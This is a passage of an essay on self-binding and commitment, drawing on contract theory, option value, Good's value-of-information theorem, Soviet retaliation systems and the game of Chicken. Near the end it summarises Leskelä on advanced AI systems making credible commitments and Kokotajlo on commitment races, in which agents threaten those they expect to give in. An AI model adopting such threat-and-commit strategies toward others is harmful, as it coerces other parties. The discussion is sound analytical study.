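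A related paper, *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2000), uses a simple version of the costs, in which describing a feature costs c and describing an act costs another c. A contingent clause, such as "search the bag if and only if it is red", therefore costs 2c. A rigid clause, such as "always search the bag", costs c, and omitting the clause costs nothing. The paper also assumes that an agent left alone always does the opposite of what the principal wants.

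Suppose c is 1 and the past self must choose which clause to write before it sees the situation. Let v be its gain when the future self takes the right act, and p the probability that the usual act is right. A contingent clause is worth v − 2, and a rigid one is worth pv − 1.

| Gain from the right act (v) | Chance that the usual act is right (p) | Contingent clause | Rigid clause | No clause | Best choice |
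|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 8 | 5 | 0 | Contingent |
| 10 | 95% | 8 | 8.5 | 0 | Rigid |
| 1.5 | 60% | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | None |

The past self takes the trouble to write a detailed rule where the stakes are high and the right act varies with the situation, accepts a rigid rule where exceptions are rare, and sets no rule where little is at stake.

Most future selves are less perverse than the agent in this model. If the future self would take the right act with probability q anyway, a rigid clause is worth writing only if (p − q)v is greater than the cost of writing it. If q is greater than p, the clause does harm even when that cost is zero. So a drinker who judges correctly 80% of the time should not follow a fixed rule that is right 70% of the time, if all mistakes are equally bad.

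In a lasting relationship, people can also rewrite a clause whenever the situation changes. Battigalli and Maggi work out when it is cheaper to write a contingent clause once. Suppose the parties count next year's costs at 90% of this year's. If a feature changes in one year out of ten, the contingent clause is better than constant rewriting only if describing the feature costs less than 0.9 times as much as rewriting the act. If it changes in four years out of ten, the contingent clause is better even when describing the feature costs 3.5 times as much. More frequent change therefore justifies more detail. Sometimes the cheapest plan is to start with a rigid clause and add the exception the first time it comes up, which would fit how supply contracts in the American natural gas industry grew more detailed over time. A past self could do the same if it expects more clear-headed moments in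 which to revise its rules. This is sensible only if the first exception is minor, such as a missed lunch, and not an emergency such as a house fire.

Lowering the cost of writing a contract doesn't make the best contract complete, either. *Optimally Coarse Contracts* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2023) studies a principal who can choose among a continuum of acts and pays to make them enforceable. If the costs come from the difficulty of telling acts apart in writing, the best contract specifies only finitely many acts, however small the costs are. A simpler example partly shows why. Suppose the right act is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the future self shares the past self's aims, and the past self wants to minimize the average squared error plus a fixed penalty for each act it permits. With n evenly spaced acts, the average squared error is 1/(12n²), which soon becomes too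 small to justify adding another act. With a penalty of 0.001 per act, the best number of acts is six. Reducing the penalty to a thousandth of that raises the best number only to about 55.

In *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), the principal pays to draft the contract and, later, to produce evidence that the agent broke it. Someone binding their future self has a similar problem with exceptions. A box that unlocks in a fire needs a detector that can recognise fires and that the future self can't trigger with a match.

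A general restriction avoids nearly all of this work. Someone who takes the telephone out of the house has dealt with all 1,048,576 situations at once without describing any of them. This saves more writing when the list of exceptions would have been longer, so past selves have the strongest reason to use a general restriction when there are the most exceptions for it to get wrong.

### Valuing an option without naming its use

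Writing more rules does not help with a situation the past self has never thought of. The past self can still protect its future self to some extent by keeping options open, because people often value an option without knowing what they will use it for. For example, someone packing for a long trip might take a penknife without being able to list what they will cut with it.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps showed how to make sense of this. He considered an agent that ranks option sets today and will choose from one of them later. Suppose that it never prefers a set to a larger set that contains it. Suppose also that if adding some options to a set brings no benefit, adding the same options to a larger set that contains it brings none either. Then the agent ranks option sets as if it were using the formula

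V(A) = sum over s of max U(a, s), where the maximum is over all a in A.

Each s is a *subjective state*, and U(a, s) is the value of option a in that state. The agent behaves as if it will learn s before it chooses.

For example, suppose a traveller can pack an umbrella, a sunhat or both, and there are two subjective states. The umbrella is worth 6 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the hat is worth 1 in the first and 5 in the second. Summed over both states, the umbrella alone is worth 8 and the hat alone is worth 6. Packing both is worth 11, because the traveller will use the umbrella in the first state and the hat in the second. Leaving the hat at home would lose the traveller the extra 3, which is the value of flexibility.

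A subjective state in this formula is only a way of valuing the options, and an economist infers it from how the agent ranks option sets. The states need not be labelled "rain" and "sun". A storm, a leaking roof and a falling bucket of water are one state if they make the traveller value the umbrella and the hat in the same way. This keeps the number of states manageable. Three options, for example, can be ranked by preference in only six ways, not counting ties, however many situations could arise.

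Kreps's formula doesn't identify the states, since many different sets of states can explain the same ranking of option sets. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini solved this by letting the agent rank sets of lotteries, where one lottery might be a 40% chance of the umbrella and a 60% chance of the hat. Lotteries reveal how strongly the agent prefers one option to another, as well as which it prefers. Under the usual assumptions about how people value lotteries, essentially only one set of subjective states then fits the ranking. The paper also allows states that count negatively, in which an attractive option makes the whole set worse.

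Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described an agent with exactly this problem in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Their agent values an option set at

V(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(b),

where both maxima are over A. Here u is how good an option is by the agent's own calm judgement, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose that an evening's work has u = 5 and v = 0, and an evening of television has u = 2 and v = 2. Work alone is worth 5, and television alone is worth 2. If both are available, the agent still works, since 5 is more than 4, but it spends 2 on resisting and ends up with 3. If the temptation of television rises to 4, the agent watches it, and the pair is worth only 2. In either case the agent would gladly give the television away.

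Kreps's agent never wants to lose an option, while Gul and Pesendorfer's never gains from a spare one. Anyone deciding on a restriction is likely to be a mixture of both. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* combines the two, and its minimum-savings rule is one result. The mixture also suggests how to judge a general restriction without a list of situations. Suppose that telephone betting costs a gambler £200 a year. He knows from experience that about once a year he also needs the telephone for something he had never imagined, and that such a call is worth about £300 to him. He should keep the telephone, even though he can't say what the next such call will be about.

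But his estimate comes from surprises that have already happened. If he has never had to call an ambulance, the average doesn't include that call, which might be the most valuable one he ever makes.

### What the past self leaves out altogether

The agent behaves as if it had given every subjective state some weight, so in effect it has already allowed for them all. A situation nobody thought of is different, and representing an agent that has left something out completely is surprisingly hard.

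In the standard model, a state is a complete description of the world, and an agent knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent considers possible. The agent therefore knows every statement that is true in all states. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) shows that an agent in this model can't be unaware of anything. An agent that has never thought of fire doesn't know that there is a fire, and doesn't know that it doesn't know. It can't know that it is unaware of fire, because it would need to have fire in mind to know that. For the same reason, it is unaware of its own unawareness.

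These assumptions contradict each other in a standard model, although they sound harmless. Let N be the statement "the agent does not know that it is unaware of fire." No agent can know that it is unaware of fire, so N is true in every state, and the agent must know N. But an agent that is unaware of fire is also unaware of that unawareness, so it does not know N. No agent in a standard model can therefore be unaware of fire. A theorist can avoid this result by giving the agent a smaller set of descriptions than the theorist has, none of which mentions fire.

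A past self that is unaware of fire has no probability for it at all, which is different from having considered fire and given it a probability of zero. It therefore leaves fire out when it works out the average loss from a restriction, and the result can be wrong by an enormous amount even though the calculation looks sensible.

The £800 spending cap in the previous section reduced the average loss from 0.040 to 0.029 for a past self that expected to need at most £1,000. But the roof might collapse, which the past self had never thought of, and the right amount to spend might then be £5,000. A free future self would overspend by its usual £200 and lose 0.04. Under the cap, it could spend only £800 and would lose 17.64. The cap would need 1,650 ordinary months, or about 137 years, to make up for this one month. The figure is so large partly because squaring the errors gives large ones much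 more weight. If the loss were simply the size of the error, the cap would still need 100 months.

A past self that had thought of roofs could have estimated how often they collapse and raised or removed the cap. This one never thought of roofs, so it made no estimate, and nothing in its calculation would have shown that one was missing.

Chávez and Shachter doubt that anyone can plan for large-world uncertainty directly. In their example, a guide must take missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. He prepares for a broken oar and a thunderstorm, but the boat springs a leak. If he had thought of leaks, something else could have gone wrong. Chávez and Shachter suggest instead testing how well a plan works when the probabilities assigned to known events are wrong, as a clue to how well it might work when something unlisted happens.

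For example, suppose an outdoor party is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while a party on the porch is worth 8 if it is dry and 6 if it rains. If the host thinks the chance of a dry day is 90%, the outdoor party has the higher expected value, 9 against 7.8. But the outdoor party is better only if that chance is above 75%. Averaged over all chances from 0 to 100%, the porch is worth 7 and the outdoor party 5. Chávez and Shachter would call the outdoor party more brittle, although it is the better choice given the host's beliefs.

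The same test would count against a restriction that helps only if the past self's probabilities are almost exactly right. The test gives only a clue, however, because a plan that copes well with any weather may still fail if the porch collapses.

### If the past self can foresee what things will be worth

Economists once commonly explained gaps in contracts by people's inability to foresee or describe everything that might happen. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that this explanation fails in the models that rely on it. People in those models can't describe future situations, but they can predict the probabilities of their possible gains and losses. Maskin and Tirole showed that this is often enough for them to do as well as if they could describe everything. If their argument carries over to self-binding, a past self that can predict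 those probabilities would often not need to describe future situations in advance.

In the simplest case, a buyer will need exactly one product from a seller next year. It will be worth £100 to her, and every other product will be worthless. Neither of them has any idea what the product will be. They can still agree that next year the seller will offer her a product of his choice, which she can either take for £90 or refuse at no cost. This is a good contract even though neither of them could describe the product in advance, because the seller gets paid only if he offers the one she needs.

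In general, the parties write the contract in terms of *payoffs*, meaning what each act is worth to each of them. For instance, two parties might agree that if three acts turn out to be possible, with payoffs of (10, 4), (6, 7) and (2, 9), they will carry out the one with payoffs of (6, 7). When the time comes, they identify which physical act that is.

It is difficult to get the parties to tell the truth about their payoffs, because no court can see what an act is worth to someone. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a procedure for dealing with this. Suppose the price depends on how much the buyer says the product is worth to her, and she says £60 when it is worth £100.

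1. The seller, who knows that she is lying, challenges her, and she pays him a large fine.
2. The seller offers her a choice designed to expose the lie. She may buy the product for £80 or have nothing. If it were worth only £60 to her, she would choose nothing. Since it is worth £100, she buys it, which proves that she lied.
3. If she had been telling the truth, she would have chosen nothing, and the seller would have had to pay a fine twice as large as the one he received.

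The seller therefore challenges only lies, and the buyer, knowing this, tells the truth. The same threat makes the seller reveal his costs. Nobody pays any fines, because the threat is enough. The parties don't have to describe everything that has become possible. Maskin and Tirole show that one party can propose an act, and the other will accept it if it is what the full procedure would have produced.

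Maskin and Tirole themselves set out limits to the argument. Suppose that a worker who makes an effort always produces a blue widget, one who shirks always produces a red one, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that paid for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly. But if nobody foresaw the colours, the parties can't recover this information later by asking about payoffs, because the colour doesn't affect them. They therefore do worse than if they had been able to describe the colours.

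Renegotiation is another problem. If the seller's challenge fails, he can't pay his fine to the buyer, because she would then have a reason to make valid challenges fail. So he has to pay an outsider, but just before he does, he and the buyer would both rather cancel the contract and share the money. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Oliver Hart and John Moore's reply to Maskin and Tirole, presents a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. According to Maskin, its result depends on people being able to renegotiate and not minding risk. If the seller does mind risk, the contract can replace the fine with a coin toss that decides whether he pays the buyer a huge sum or receives the same sum from her. He wants to avoid this gamble, but the buyer gains nothing from it on average.

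Battigalli and Maggi reply that the procedure doesn't change their results, because the parties in their model can wait to write the contract until they have seen the situation. A past self doesn't have this option, since it would not need to bind itself if it could wait for the situation and still choose with a clear head.

### When the future self is the only witness

Maskin and Tirole's procedure needs two people who both know what has happened, so that each can challenge the other's false claims. When someone binds his future self, that future self is often the only one who knows. A man who has locked up his car keys might try to copy the procedure by writing, "I may have the keys if the trip is worth more than £50 to me." If he is drunk at midnight and says that it is, nobody who knows better is there to challenge him.

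He could try to replace the challenger with a price. Suppose the box opens only if he gives £60 to charity. He values the trip to buy more drink at £10 when sober, but at £80 at midnight, so he pays. The test measures what he is willing to pay at midnight, as it would for any buyer, but he had wanted to know what the trip was worth by his sober standards.

If he knew that drink always adds £70 to what a trip seems to be worth, he could set the price at £120 and get the rule he wanted, although he would lose the £120 whenever he had a good reason to drive. If he doesn't know how much drink adds, the price doesn't help much, because a man willing to pay £120 might be sober with an urgent errand or very drunk with a trivial one. He also can't find out which by asking his future self about payoffs. Whether he has been drinking is a bit like the colour of the widget. It is evidence about how far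 to trust him, and the rule can depend on it only if he thought of it beforehand.

Foreseeing payoffs isn't enough in this setting. The saver in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* foresees every need in a continuous range and still can't get its future self to spend the right amount for each. This is consistent with Maskin and Tirole, who claim only that being unable to describe situations does no *additional* harm. Maskin stresses that facts a court can't check may still stop the parties from reaching the best outcome. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the facts afterwards, and only conjecture that their result extends to cases where one party doesn't.

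Even if the conjecture is right, it probably won't help someone who binds himself with a physical restriction. A contract can refer to "the act worth most to both of us" because people will interpret it later. A rope, a locked box or an empty cupboard blocks particular physical things that the past self has to choose in advance. To use anything like Maskin and Tirole's procedure, he needs another person who sees the situation and doesn't share the temptation. He then relies on that person's judgement as well as on the restriction.

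The procedure also works only if people can foresee the payoffs. Maskin and Tirole were criticising models that already assumed this foresight, and they did not claim that real people have it. Maskin concedes that it "may well be too much to expect". In a survey of the field, Tirole (1999) describes a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they find it costly to deal with every contingency.

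Later work assumes that thinking through contingencies takes effort. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008), people therefore rely on rules of thumb and leave their contracts incomplete. *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud) finds that people who need time to deliberate may leave some future decisions open and agree only on who will make them.

Some past selves meet Maskin and Tirole's condition even though they can't describe the situations they will face. A gambler who has never imagined a gas leak may still have a fair idea of how much a telephone can matter in a bad year. The past self that set the £800 cap didn't meet the condition, because it had never considered that it might need £5,000 in a single month, whether for a collapsing roof or anything else.

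## What a less capable future self costs

A gambler gains by giving up his telephone only if the calls to his bookmaker would have hurt him more than his other calls would have helped him. He could work this out exactly if he could list every call he would have made.

### One capacity in a hundred situations

Suppose that 100 situations are equally likely. A future self with a telephone misuses it in 4 of them and loses 30 each time. In the other 96 it makes a useful call and gains 2. Removing the telephone avoids losses of 4 × 30 = 120 but gives up gains of 96 × 2 = 192. The past self ends up worse off by 72 in total, or 0.72 per situation on average, even though a misuse does fifteen times as much harm as a useful call does good.

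Suppose the past self locks the telephone only while races are on. This narrow ban prevents 3 of the 4 misuses but also blocks 10 useful calls. Preventing the misuses saves 0.90 and blocking the useful calls loses 0.20, so the past self gains 0.70.

| Loss from each misuse | Average gain from removing the telephone | Average gain from the narrow ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.72 | 0.70 | Ban |
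| 100 | 2.08 | 2.80 | Ban |
| 200 | 6.08 | 5.80 | Removal |

If each misuse causes a loss of 100, removing the telephone is much better than leaving it alone, but the ban is better still. Removal is then the right choice only if no ban this accurate is available.

In general, let m be the chance of a misuse and L the loss from it, and let g be the chance of a good use and G the gain from it. Removing the capacity is better than leaving it alone when mL is greater than gG, which in the example means when L is above 48. If a ban catches a share c of the misuses and blocks a share w of the good uses, removal is better than the ban when

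(1 − c)mL > (1 − w)gG.

The left side is the harm from misuses that the ban fails to prevent, and the right side is the value of the useful calls it still allows. Here the ban fails to prevent one misuse and allows 86 useful calls worth 172 in total, so removal is better than the ban only when a single misuse does more than 172 in harm.

These sums include all 96 useful calls, but a past self thinking of giving up its telephone has probably thought much harder about the misuses, since they prompted the idea. Suppose it can list only 40 of the useful calls. It then expects to save 1.20 and lose 0.80, so removal looks like a gain of 0.40 when it is a loss of 0.72. It will see that removal is a loss only if it can list more than 60 useful calls.

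The same oversight has little effect on its estimate of what the ban gains. If it thinks of only 4 of the 10 useful calls that the ban blocks, it expects to gain 0.82 instead of 0.70. The error is 0.12, compared with 1.12 for removal, because the ban still allows most of the forgotten calls.

Past selves also overlook misuses. This favours removal, because a ban aimed at known misuses will usually miss the overlooked ones. If 3 of the 96 apparently useful calls were really misuses, removing the telephone would be better than leaving it alone. If 5 were, removal would also be better than the ban.

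A past self that judges its capacities one at a time can also underestimate the loss from giving up several. Suppose that an emergency comes up in one situation out of a hundred, that dealing with it is worth 200, and that either a telephone or a car is enough to do so. Giving up either one makes no difference in emergencies as long as the other is still there. Someone who checks each separately and then gives up both loses an average of 2.00 per situation.

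If the list of situations is complete, a capacity's expected value already includes the flexibility it provides, and Chávez and Shachter show that adding something extra for flexibility would count it twice. They measure how brittle an act is by how far it falls short, on average, of the best act in each situation, and they prove that the least brittle act is always the one with the highest expected value. An extra allowance makes sense only for things that the expected value leaves out, such as situations that aren't on the list or the chance to learn something before choosing.

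### Why free information doesn't hurt a lone agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, provided the agent is rational and acts alone. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had made a closely related argument in 1931.

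One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him if the weather is fine and −10 if it rains, staying at home is worth 0, and the chance of fine weather is 70%. With no forecast he should go, and the trip is worth 4 on average. With a perfect forecast he goes only when it will be fine, which is worth 7 on average. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather turns out to be, he goes when it predicts fine weather and stays at home otherwise, which is worth 5 on average. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, he should go whatever it predicts, so he still gets 4 on average, the same as with no forecast.

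The proof is short. Let P(s, e) be the probability that the situation is s and the observation gives the result e. An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result, while an agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. Therefore

sum over e of max [sum over s of P(s, e)u(a, s)] ≥ max [sum over e and s of P(s, e)u(a, s)],

where both maxima are over the acts a. The two sides are equal only if some act is best for every result. This is the earlier proof about option sets again, with policies in place of acts: the agent that looks can follow any policy that depends on e, including the policy of ignoring e.

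Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out what the proof assumes:

1. The information costs no money, time or opportunity.
2. Getting it doesn't affect any event that determines how well the acts turn out.
3. The agent maximises expected utility.
4. It updates by *conditionalizing*, which means that it rules out whatever the new evidence excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else.
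5. It knows in advance that it will do this.

They also describe a case in which these assumptions may not be enough. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points to 53, he learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so he thinks the number is probably even, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, and loses. At an even position he would bet on odd and lose too, so looking at the clock costs him 60 cents for certain, while an observer who didn't look would have declined either bet. When the hand is at 53, he would avoid the mistake if he knew exactly what he had learned, because no other position produces that evidence, but his eyesight isn't good enough for him to know this. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence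 can work like this, and Ahmed and Salow argue that a principle that depends on the answer is not a platitude.

Good's theorem also requires exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. An agent has imprecise beliefs if, for example, it thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 50%. A past self may well have imprecise beliefs about situations it knows little about. The theorem also doesn't account for other people, who may treat an agent differently because of what it knows.

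The assumption that matters most for self-binding is that the agent will use the information as its past self would want. Suppose the photographer wakes up on Sunday wanting to stay in bed, and uses any prediction of rain as an excuse. If the forecast is right 60% of the time, staying at home whenever it predicts rain gets him 3 instead of 4 by his Saturday standards, so on Saturday he would do well to unplug the radio. But if the forecast is right 80% of the time, staying at home is the right response to a prediction of rain, and unplugging the radio leaves him 1 worse off. To decide whether to unplug it, he has to know how accurate the forecast is as well as how lazy he will be.

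Bad reasoning can have the same effect as laziness. Ahmed and Salow mention a 1989 analysis by the economist John Geanakoplos in which free information can harm agents that are forgetful or stubborn, or that believe what they wish were true. A past self that expects such faults has a reason to restrict what its future self learns. It doesn't have that reason merely because its future self will reach a different conclusion, since learning can be expected to change one's conclusions.

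### Choices that can't be undone

Permanently removing a capacity also gives up the chance to change one's mind later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of loss in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Their work concerned the development of natural land, and Fisher (1997) restates it simply in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

A planner can preserve or develop a piece of wild land in each of two periods, but development can't be undone. Before the second period starts, the planner learns that period's benefits, which are X if the land is still wild and Y if it is developed. A planner who preserves the land now and waits to decide what to do next can expect E[max(X, Y)] in the second period, where E is the average over everything that might happen. A planner who preserves the land now but also commits now to a second-period choice can expect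 at most the larger of E[X] and E[Y]. The first amount minus the second is the *option value* of preserving the land. It can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt in Good's proof.

Option value depends on both a prospect of learning and the freedom to postpone the decision, but not on a dislike of risk. Fisher points out that postponing gains nothing if the planner learns nothing by waiting, and that the information is worthless if the planner can no longer act on it.

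*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works out a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce corn that grows back every year. The example assumes a 25% chance that preserving the land will bring any future benefit and a 90% chance that developing it will. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development, yet the option value is $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would develop it for any immediate gain.

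Suppose the gambler can't use a partial lock on his telephone and doesn't know whether each misuse will cost 30 or 100. He thinks these are equally likely and will find out after a year. If he gives up the telephone for good, then in every later period he will gain 2.08 if misuses cost 100 and lose 0.72 if they cost 30, an average gain of 0.68. If he can reconnect it after the year, he will do so only if misuses cost 30, and his average gain rises to 1.04. A permanent restriction therefore leaves him 0.36 worse off per period, on average, than a temporary one, although either would have looked like a good idea when he chose it.

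This assumes that the gambler finds out what misuses cost while he has no telephone. Fisher and Hanemann similarly assume that what the planner learns doesn't depend on whether the land has been developed. If the gambler could find out only by gambling, giving up the telephone would also stop him learning. But someone who has never lived without a telephone may have to try it to find out whether he likes living without one, which is a reason to give it up for a month.

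A restriction works because it is hard to undo. If the gambler can reconnect the telephone whenever he likes, he will reconnect it just before a race. A past self therefore often has to give up some option value to get any restraint at all. It gives up the least if, like Ulysses, it knows when the temptation will end, because it can set the restriction to end then too.

### Losing the means to notice a mistake

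The restrictions discussed so far limit only what the future self can do. Others also limit its ability to tell that the restriction was a mistake.

Suppose a restriction does 0.72 units of harm a month, and each month there is a 50% chance that the future self will notice this and lift it. The restriction lasts two months on average and does 1.44 units of harm in total. If it also dulls the future self, so that the chance of noticing falls to 5% a month, it lasts twenty months on average and does 14.40 units of harm, ten times as much. A past self that calculated only the monthly harm would see no difference between the two cases.

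A future self can repair a bad restriction only if it can see that something is going wrong, connect the problem with the restriction, and do something about it. A smoker who has flushed his cigarettes can still do all of this, but a person who stops following the news because a war upsets him may not hear that the war has ended. Memory matters for similar reasons. Someone who destroys his records loses the reasons for his restrictions, and may go on obeying a rule after the danger behind it has gone. Good treated looking up what one already knows as a kind of observation, so his theorem also covers an agent that could consult its own records without time or effort.

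Other people can sometimes notice the mistake instead, but they need to know what the restriction was for. They must also be willing to believe a future self who says the restriction is no longer needed, even though the past self may have told them not to.

### Automatic retaliation

The hardest case for the argument so far is a threat that works only if nobody can call it off. After a nuclear attack, retaliating won't undo the damage, so a country's surviving leaders might decide not to. An enemy who expects this has less to fear from attacking. A machine that retaliates automatically would remove the doubt about whether the country would respond, but only by removing the leaders' judgement, which they would also need to recognise a false alarm.

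In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä discusses such machines as one of several ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to one another. Their advantage is that they are simple, so an outsider may be able to see what one will do even if he can't understand the agent that built it. Her other examples are a company that makes an investment it can't reverse and an army that mobilises troops who would be too costly to recall.

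Leskelä argues that this simplicity is also the main weakness. A simple mechanism can't adapt to events its builder didn't predict, and nobody can easily correct it once it is running. It is unlikely to be detailed enough to follow the commitments an agent would ideally make in a complex situation, and it probably couldn't represent most worthwhile contracts. The builder also has to choose the conditions that trigger it, which requires a good understanding of the other parties and of everything else that might set it off. She thinks simple mechanisms suit destructive threats better than complicated trade agreements. Even then, the builder may have left itself a way out of the commitment.

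A calculation with invented figures shows why the trigger is so hard to design. Suppose a real attack comes once in a thousand years and sensors report a false one every ten years. If the sensors never miss a real attack, about 99 alarms out of 100 are false, and a machine that retaliated after every alarm would nearly always be making a terrible mistake. Now suppose the machine also requires the line to military headquarters to be dead, which happens in half of all real attacks but only one false alarm in a thousand. With this second condition, about five triggers out of six are real. But if an earthquake can both set off the sensors and cut the line, so that the line is dead in one false alarm out of ten, fewer than one trigger in twenty is real, and the designer can't account for this without having thought of earthquakes.

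Leskelä supports her argument with the Soviet Union's retaliation system and with mistaken near-launches caused by unforeseen details such as unusual weather. She writes that the Soviet Union presumably built control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the best-known system, Perimeter or Dead Hand, left the decision to launch to a person. If Perimeter detected signs of a nuclear attack, it checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack followed for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down. If the links were down, it gave the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

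A West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Valery Yarynich, who spent his career on Soviet nuclear forces, also describes a handful of duty officers who might have had to make the launch decision. RAND calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which is compatible with an officer making the final choice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the system has safeguards and is less automatic than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, but worries that such a system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust.

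The false alarms are also separate from automatic retaliation. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, warns that a false alarm or a misreading of early-warning data might lead to an accidental launch. RAND treats an early-warning false alarm and a mistaken indication of attack by Dead Hand as different scenarios, and notes that the former could lead either American or Russian forces to launch. Alarms set off by unusual weather, like those Leskelä mentions, would support her argument to the extent that they show designers can't foresee everything that will trigger their sensors. But an error in a warning system isn't evidence that an automatic system nearly launched by itself, and a person who receives the warning can still doubt it.

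WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two Soviet sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say that Perimeter was meant to stop the country's own leaders from launching too early in a crisis. Leaders who knew that retaliation was still possible after an attack would have less reason to act on an uncertain warning. If this is right, Perimeter restrained them by giving them another option rather than by restricting them. It was less effective as a threat because the Soviet Union kept it secret, which Yarynich called "utter stupidity".

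### When the past self should remove the capacity anyway

A past self sometimes has good reason to want a less capable future self. If the divergence is large enough, most of what the future self would do with a capacity is harmful, so removing it sacrifices little good use. Suppose that in the telephone example the future self misuses the telephone in 40 situations out of 100 and makes useful calls in the other 60. Removing the telephone then gains 10.80 on average, while a ban that blocks 30 of the misuses and 10 of the useful calls gains only 8.80.

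A capable future self may also be better at getting round a ban. When a misuse costs 100, the ban in the original example is better than removal only because it catches 3 misuses out of 4. If the gambler finds a bookmaker who takes bets between races, and the ban catches only 2, the ban gains 1.80 and removal gains 2.08. Schelling had similar trouble with his rule about tobacco after dinner. A past self that expects its future self to look for loopholes should assume that a ban will catch fewer misuses than it appears to, and should lower its estimate further the more inventive the future self is.

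The case for removal is even stronger when misuses are ruinous. If the harm from each misuse is 1,000, removal gains 38.08 and the original ban gains 29.80, because the one misuse that gets past the ban outweighs all the useful calls it still allows. Even if each useful call were worth ten times as much, removal would still be better than leaving the telephone alone.

Option value can also favor removing an option. Someone who keeps sleeping pills out of the house during a depression can buy more when he is well, whereas an overdose may be impossible to undo. The restriction is the reversible choice, so it preserves his later choices. The *precautionary principle* in environmental law rests on a similar concern. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote a 1995 French law under which a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against a risk of large and irreversible damage, as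 long as the cost is acceptable.

That condition about cost also matters for self-binding, because lacking a capacity can be ruinous too. A household that gets rid of its sleeping pills may lose some sleep, but one that gets rid of its telephone may be unable to call an ambulance, and a resulting death is as irreversible as one from an overdose.

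## Committing early and refusing to learn when others respond

By Good's theorem, a lone agent can't expect to do worse by getting free information. The theorem doesn't cover the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash, and each gets −10.

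Suppose one driver waits to see what the other does. If she keeps coming, he will swerve, because swerving gives him −1 and crashing gives him −10. If she knows this, she drives on and gets 1. Now suppose he says he will drive straight and puts on a blindfold while she watches. He can still turn the wheel, but only the sight of her still coming would have made him do it. She can no longer make him swerve by driving on, so she swerves, and he gets 1 instead of −1. Being able to see would have left him 2 worse off. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because his ability to look changes what she does.

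The driver's refusal to look has to be public, since a secret refusal only keeps the driver from seeing. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman (2022) study agents who can publicly refuse to view private information that somebody else has arranged for them. They find that a designer who overlooks this possibility may get results far from those intended, even when the aim is to benefit the agents.

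A blindfolded driver also can't see whether the other driver has done the same. Let q be the chance that she has already committed herself to driving on, and assume that she swerves if she hasn't. A driver who commits gets −10 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − 11q. One who waits always ends up swerving, so he averages −q. Committing is better only if

1 − 11q > −q, that is, if q < 1/10.

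| Chance that the other driver has committed (q) | Average from committing | Average from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 30% | −2.30 | −0.30 |
| 100% | −10.00 | −1.00 |

The threshold depends on how bad a crash is. If a crash meant a loss of 100, committing would be worthwhile only if q were below 1 in 100. q also includes the chance that an uncommitted driver misses the signal and drives on, since the crash is the same.

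Compared with waiting, committing can gain at most 1 but can lose 9. A driver who thinks q is 5% expects to gain 0.50 by committing. If q is really 30%, he loses 2.00 on average. He had to estimate q before he could see the other car, and the commitment then stops him from using what he sees.

### Racing to decide first

Each driver would like to commit before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo generalises this problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one made only to exploit it. Reputation usually keeps both habits in check, because a child who hands over his lunch money today may have to hand it over again tomorrow. But where the stakes are high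 enough, or reputation matters little enough, the agent that commits first can largely control what the others do.

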